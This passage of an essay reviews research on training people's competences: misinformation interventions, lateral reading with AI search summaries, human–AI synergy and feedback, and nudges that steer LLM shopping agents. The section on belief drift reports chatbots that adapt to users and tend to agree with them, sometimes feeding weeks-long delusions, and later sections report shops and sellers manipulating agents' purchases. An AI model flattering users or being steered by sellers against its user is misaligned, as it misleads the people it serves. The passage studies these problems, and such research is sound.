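| Accuracy prompts | Remind people to think about accuracy | Subtle |

The tips come closest to a boost, because people can apply them to any story. Warning labels, norm cues and accuracy prompts are closer to nudges, although labels also inform people. The tips did far better than the norm cues and accuracy prompts, which gives some support to boosting. The comparison gives no reason to prefer tips to labels where labels are available. As with health statistics, the skill has an advantage where nobody has supplied a label.

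The weak showing of accuracy prompts fits earlier evidence, which also found a small absolute effect. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, a 2022 analysis of many experiments, reported that the prompts increased sharing discernment by 71.7%. Discernment is people's willingness to share true headlines minus their willingness to share false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.053 without a prompt, and the prompt added 0.038. The relative increase is large because the starting value was so small, so Hertwig's rule of asking for absolute numbers applies to misinformation research too.

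Gollwitzer and colleagues also wanted to know how each intervention changes a decision. They used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence:

evidence at time t = starting point + drift rate × t + random noise

A person shares the story when the evidence reaches an upper threshold and rejects it when the evidence reaches a lower one. Researchers estimate the model's parameters from what people choose and how long they take. The starting point reflects an initial leaning, the drift rate reflects how well the person processes the content, and the distance between the thresholds reflects caution.

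Warning labels shifted people's initial leaning in the right direction, before they had weighed the story itself. Media literacy tips acted later, improving how people processed the content and making them more cautious before they decided. The tips apparently helped people think better about the news. Herzog and Hertwig want this kind of evidence because it tests whether a boost works as its designers intended. The conclusion depends on the model being a fair description of how people decide.

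Age, political conservatism and social media use predicted how well people chose what to share, but the interventions worked about as well for people at higher risk of sharing false news as for others. They also worked whether or not a story was sensational, believable or politically congenial. *A Unified Framework for Understanding and Intervening on False News Sharing*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects were also similar across levels of analytical thinking. This is encouraging, because boosts might have mainly helped people who already reason well.

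More demanding training may benefit people less evenly. When Marten, Aßmann and colleagues (2025) taught students to consider who had written a text and to check its claims against other sources, better readers gained more. People also have to be willing to take the training. In *Self-Selection into Digital Literacy Interventions Against Misinformation*, Stock, Hertwig and Kozyreva (2026) study this through an experiment with 7,000 people in Germany and the United States, which combines random assignment with letting people choose an intervention.

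### Do the effects last, and do they reach real feeds?

Evidence is mixed on how long the effects of training last. In the study by Marten and colleagues, students were still better at judging sources and debunking claims about four weeks after the training. Research on media literacy tips has also found improvements that lasted several weeks. But AlphaGalileo's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* describes a study in which Uppsala University researchers followed 459 Swedish upper secondary students. The students played a game about online manipulation, took part in a digital fact-checking workshop or had lessons on misinformation within their ordinary subjects. None of these short interventions had a long-term effect on the students' ability to tell credible from misleading news.

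The Swedish result matters because it comes from ordinary classrooms, where a government would use such training. It also contrasts with the course in natural frequencies, which people could apply just as well three months later. Converting percentages into counts is a fixed procedure, and learners can tell from the problem when to use it. A misleading post has no such cue, so people have to remember to be suspicious as well as what to do next.

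To remedy this, Herzog and Hertwig suggest that trainers ask people to plan when and where they will use a boost, and to think about what might stop them. A lateral reader might decide, "If I see a health claim from a site I don't know, I will look up the site before I read on." Such plans help people reach other goals, but researchers would need to test whether the plans also help people keep reading laterally.

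The published record may also be too favourable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, discusses a review of community programmes for health literacy in which only seven of 1,117 articles met the criteria. The statement also warns of possible publication bias.

Field tests on social media are especially difficult because researchers depend on the platform to deliver the intervention. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran field studies on Twitter/X and found no clear effect on what people shared. But the platform matched users so imprecisely that only about 7.5% of the people they targeted saw the intervention. If it changed only those who saw it, the average effect across the whole targeted group would be about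 13 times smaller than the effect on them, and easy to miss. Roozenbeek and colleagues attribute the result to poor delivery and do not conclude that the intervention failed. They also found that the results could change with the statistical method and with whether they looked at one hour or a whole day.

### Lateral reading and AI-written summaries

Kozyreva and colleagues expected boosts to withstand technological change better than other measures. Search engines that place an AI-written summary above their results test this expectation, and it is not yet known whether lateral reading still works with them.

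Lateral reading works because a reader can compare several sources and see who is behind each. A summary merges those sources into one text. If it relies on the website being checked, or on others that copy from it, the reader may mistake the summary for independent confirmation. But a summary could also make lateral reading easier. Many people give up a search after a few seconds, and a short, accurate description of who funds a website would give them most of what they need.

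People could adapt lateral reading to search summaries by treating the summary as one more source and opening the pages it links to. This takes extra effort when the summary makes further reading seem unnecessary. It is related to the separate skill of checking a chatbot's answers. An experiment could largely settle whether training in lateral reading still helps as much when summaries appear. Researchers would train one group and leave another untrained, then give half of each group search results with summaries and half without. If the trained group's advantage were smaller with summaries, the training would need a new lesson on how to use them.

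## Learning to use AI advice and chatbots

AI-written search summaries are one form of AI advice. People also get such advice on medical scans, house prices and personal problems, and they have to decide whether to follow it. Deciding this well is a separate skill from being good at the task.

### When to follow an AI's advice

An invented example shows how much the skill can improve accuracy. A person judges equal numbers of type A and type B cases and is right on 75% of each. An AI is right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B, so it is also right on 75% overall. If the person follows the AI on type A and their own judgement on type B, they are right on 82.5% of all cases, the average of 90% and 75%.

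The person must first learn which type is which. If q is the share of cases that the person assigns to the correct type, then

accuracy = 67.5% + q × 15%

Someone who guesses the type (q = 0.5) scores 75%, so the AI's advice adds nothing. Someone who gets the types backwards (q = 0) scores 67.5% and would do better to ignore the AI. To learn which type is which, people need to find out who was right when they and the AI disagreed. Outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer after each case, gives them this information.

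Human–AI synergy occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It has been rare in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so this is a small loss. People with AI still did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64), though often the AI alone would have done better still.

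The average combines a gain from working together where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss, compared with the AI alone, where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73% accuracy in two tasks. People classified bird images with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers.

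Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This fits the results for the bird images. The results for the hotel reviews also have a simpler explanation. People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question do little better than chance, so they have little knowledge to add.

### Feedback and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether AI systems explained their advice, although many designers had hoped that explanations would make the systems easier to judge. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the experiments had given people too little chance to learn, as they wrote in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Hertwig and Herzog are among the article's twelve authors, and Herzog led the work with Julian Berger.

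They went back to the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. Typically, people judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition. In the invented example, someone who judged 30 cases without feedback would never learn which of the AI's answers were right. With feedback, they would see the AI get about 13 or 14 of 15 type A cases right and about 9 of 15 type B cases, which would be enough to suspect a difference. Lejarraga and Hertwig similarly found that older experiments with practice and feedback gave a more favourable picture of human judgement.

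Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. It averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, and they call the evidence for a difference tentative. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its advice. The table gives the average synergy (g), the 95% credible interval, which is the range that probably contains the true value, and the number of results:

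| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 results | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 results |
| Without AI explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 results | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 results |

The clearest result is the loss when people got explanations but no feedback. Perhaps explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. The gain from having both is less certain because its interval includes zero. The estimated difference between the two groups with explanations was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

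No study varied feedback experimentally, so the link may not be causal. Studies with feedback may have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Berger and colleagues added the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 models. But the supplement to the preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), lists only five publications that offered both feedback and explanations, so the 24 results are far from 24 independent tests. The tasks in these publications included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying beer reviews and identifying leaves.

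The team reported the same main figures in the preprint and the published article, but made weaker claims in the article. In the preprint, they wrote that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can check the AI's reliability through feedback. They changed "only" to "mainly" in the article, and "crucial" to "promising" in its title.

The re-analysis could also understate the value of learning, because most studies reported average performance over all trials, including the early ones, when people had hardly begun to learn. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, people came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when the task gave them useful signals about its quality.

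Such signals are often delayed or missing at work. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and an employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. All the studies took place in laboratories or online, where researchers could supply the answers. Organisations that want their staff to learn when to trust an AI would have to collect outcomes and report them back, which takes longer and costs more than adding an explanation to the screen.

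In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Herzog says that conversation with a chatbot could make personalised feedback easier to give. He adds that people still need to find out what is correct, because a chatbot's answers can be wrong and "do not constitute independent feedback". *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that teams checking published research gained no measurable advantage from using language models, and tended to detect fewer major errors than teams without them.

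### AI as a teacher

Synergy measures how well people do while they have the AI. Stefan Herzog and Matija Franklin (2024) proposed in *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* that AI could also make people more competent. Explainable AI gives people some account of how it reached an output. As Berger and colleagues summarise the idea, this can draw people's attention to the features of a case that matter and indicate how the AI uses them. A trainee doctor who sees that an AI relies mostly on two of a dozen symptoms might learn to check those two first.

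The decision tree for spotting banks in danger shows how this could work. Its four questions are the whole model, so a bank supervisor who has used it for a while could apply it from memory. A large neural network has no such short set of rules. Any brief explanation of it is a simplification, so people who study the explanation may learn rules that the network doesn't use.

Explanations count as a long-term boost only if people still decide better without the AI. To test this, researchers would have to take the AI away and compare people who had received explanations with people who had received only answers. The results on synergy don't test this because they measure people's performance with the AI present.

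Some evidence suggests that people can learn from machines in this way. The German science news service idw describes a study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development on strategies that machines had discovered. Thomas Eisenmann, who co-led the study, said that understandable discoveries can help people develop new skills and preserve them over time.

*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* points to growing evidence that fluent AI assistance can improve people's work while weakening the deeper thinking that lasting learning requires. A student who receives a finished proof with a clear explanation may hand in better homework but still be unable to write a proof in the exam. An AI meant to teach would therefore sometimes have to withhold its answer until the student has tried the problem.

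### How long use of chatbots can shift beliefs

People often ask chatbots questions that have no established correct answer and return to the same subject for weeks. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this kind of use. Herzog is one of the paper's five authors. The framework also draws on work on boosting and self-nudging by Hertwig, who is not an author.

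Lopez-Lopez and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the way a user and a chatbot influence each other. People's existing beliefs affect what they ask. They leave part of the thinking to the chatbot and tend to trust its replies, while the chatbot adapts to their preferences and tends to agree with them. Its replies then shape the next question. For example, someone who suspects that a food intolerance is making them tired might ask which foods are most often to blame, and then how to avoid them. Two weeks later they may feel certain of the cause without having taken a test or asked about any other explanation.

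The framework uses the term "drift" for gradual changes that people often don't notice. Cognitive drift is a change in people's beliefs, their confidence or what they accept as good enough evidence. Behavioural drift is a change in what people do, for instance when someone who used to explore political arguments with a chatbot starts sharing its claims without checking them. Friends and relatives may then adopt the claims, or the lower standard of evidence, without using a chatbot themselves.

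Drift can be good, since learning also changes beliefs gradually. But it can be harmful even when a chatbot's answers are accurate. People treat fluency, coherence and quick replies as signs that a source is reliable, so they can become more confident than the evidence warrants.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore want to strengthen metacognition. This means monitoring one's own thinking, such as one's confidence, and deciding on that basis whether to continue, check or act. They identify four points at which people can do this:

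| Point for intervention | When it applies | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the interaction | Before a task with real consequences | Decide whether the chatbot is to serve as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. |
| Calibrating confidence | During a conversation | If an answer feels unusually smooth or persuasive, ask for the strongest counterargument. |
| Detecting drift | Over days or weeks | On noticing repeated rewording of the same question, pause or ask for alternatives. |
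| Deciding to act | Before acting on the chatbot's advice | Make at least one independent check, and a more thorough one if more is at stake. |

The rules are meant to be easy enough to become habits. People can also build some of them into the chatbot through self-nudging, for example by giving it a standing instruction to argue against their view.

This framework is a proposal that has not been tested as a training programme. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for experiments with repeated conversations, because a single exchange can't reveal drift. They illustrate the danger with press reports, including one about a person who spent weeks in a delusional conversation about a supposedly groundbreaking mathematical theory. Such cases show that serious harm can occur, but not how common it is or whether the four rules would have prevented it.

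Some of the rules are harder to follow than others. A rule that begins "if an answer feels unusually persuasive" works only for people who notice the feeling and take it as a reason for caution. Drift makes this harder because persuasive answers come to feel normal. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also suggest a weekly review, for which people need only a calendar.

The independent check is probably the strongest of the four rules. A chatbot can write a fluent argument for either side, so its counterargument may broaden a person's thinking without showing which side is right. Consulting a doctor, an official statistic or an unrelated source brings in new evidence, much as lateral reading does. As with training against false news, trials should test whether the rules just make people doubt everything.

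### What to learn when the AI is usually right

The experiments behind the synergy results used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become much stronger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

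Park Jung-min (2026) reports on the South Korean news site iNews24 that the physicians were generalists and internists, whereas specialists or teams normally handle such cases. A study with real patients has begun at a Boston hospital. But the AI outperformed the physicians by so much that a generalist who always overruled it would usually be wrong. Even if the physicians had solved all of the 17% of cases that the AI missed, only the AI would have solved another 64%.

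Suppose that, in the invented example, a new version of the AI is right on 95% of type A and 80% of type B. Someone who always follows it is now right 87.5% of the time, while someone who keeps to the old lesson and trusts their own judgement on type B is right only 85% of the time. What people learn about an AI can go out of date with the next release, so they need to keep checking its record and be willing to give up a role they used to perform well.

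Even a weaker judge can sometimes improve on a stronger one. Suppose that, on one type of case, a person who feels very sure is right 95% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The person should overrule the AI in those cases and defer to it elsewhere. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a method by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues that uses this principle to combine human and machine judgements according to confidence. The combination can outperform both, even in tasks where the AI is better than the human.

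The method needs people whose confidence reflects how likely they are to be right. This calibration therefore remains valuable as AI improves, but drift may damage it. People can protect it by writing down their own answer, and how sure they are, before they see the AI's answer.

They also need to know whether the AI has given them any new evidence. An MIT study described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* found that even a very capable assistant doesn't improve people's accuracy if they don't realise it is telling them something they already know. This misunderstanding can even make the team perform worse. If a doctor and an AI have both examined the same scan, the AI's agreement shouldn't reassure the doctor as much as a separate blood test would. But Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that people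 and AI tend to make different errors, so each can catch some of the other's.

Constant deference could erode these abilities. Herzog warns that "offloading" mental work to AI may lead to a loss of skills. A hospital could ask doctors to diagnose some cases before they see the AI's answer. This would keep them in practice and show whether their judgement still adds anything, but it takes time. If their judgement no longer helped even when they felt sure, the hospital would have to justify the exercise as insurance against AI failures.

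Making a good choice also takes more than a correct diagnosis. An AI may predict better than the patient which treatment will prolong life, but the patient has to decide how many side effects to accept for a few more months. Boosting aims to help people choose in line with their own goals, so although better predictions reduce the need for some competences, people still need to be able to weigh such trade-offs.

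### When software agents choose for people

People can also hand over the choice itself. Software agents built on language models can visit a shop's website, compare products and buy one. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether nudges work on such agents. They sent 3,600 agents, running on six recent models, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent had to choose between two products in six categories. The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the target product:

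| What the shop did | Agents without reasoning | Agents with high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected the product | 92% | 86% |
| Said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

With more reasoning, the default had less effect and the appeal to other customers had more, though the models varied. At high reasoning effort, the default no longer worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the preselected product only 48% of the time.

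A high percentage does not prove that the agents chose badly, because their instructions expressed no preference between the products and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one of two similar items. The results are more worrying if a shop can use the same cues to sell something that doesn't suit the customer. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that nudges such as "best seller" labels shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, while price, ratings, order and nudges shifted some agents' choices by 90 points or more.

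In this situation, the most useful competence is probably being able to state one's goals. Cherep and colleagues gave some agents a short description of the user, such as being on a tight budget or distrusting expert recommendations. People can write such instructions too, and add a spending limit or require the agent to show two alternatives before it buys. This extends self-nudging from one's own surroundings to the agent's. But people must know what they want before they see the options, which is hard with unfamiliar products.

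Learning to recognise nudges would help less, because people may never visit the page that influenced their agent, and might notice nothing if they did. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied changes that influence AI agents without making choices noticeably harder for people. They analysed over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, listings contained significantly more information that a model could use to predict an agent's choice. A study with human participants found little or no such change for people.

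These data are observational, and the change needn't be deliberate, since sellers may have copied successful listings. Agents' choices became more predictable, but the agents did not necessarily choose worse products. No shopper could discover such a pattern from a few purchases, but researchers or regulators can run thousands of agents through different versions of a page and see what changes their choices. Delegated shopping therefore strengthens the case for the regulation that Hertwig wants alongside boosts.
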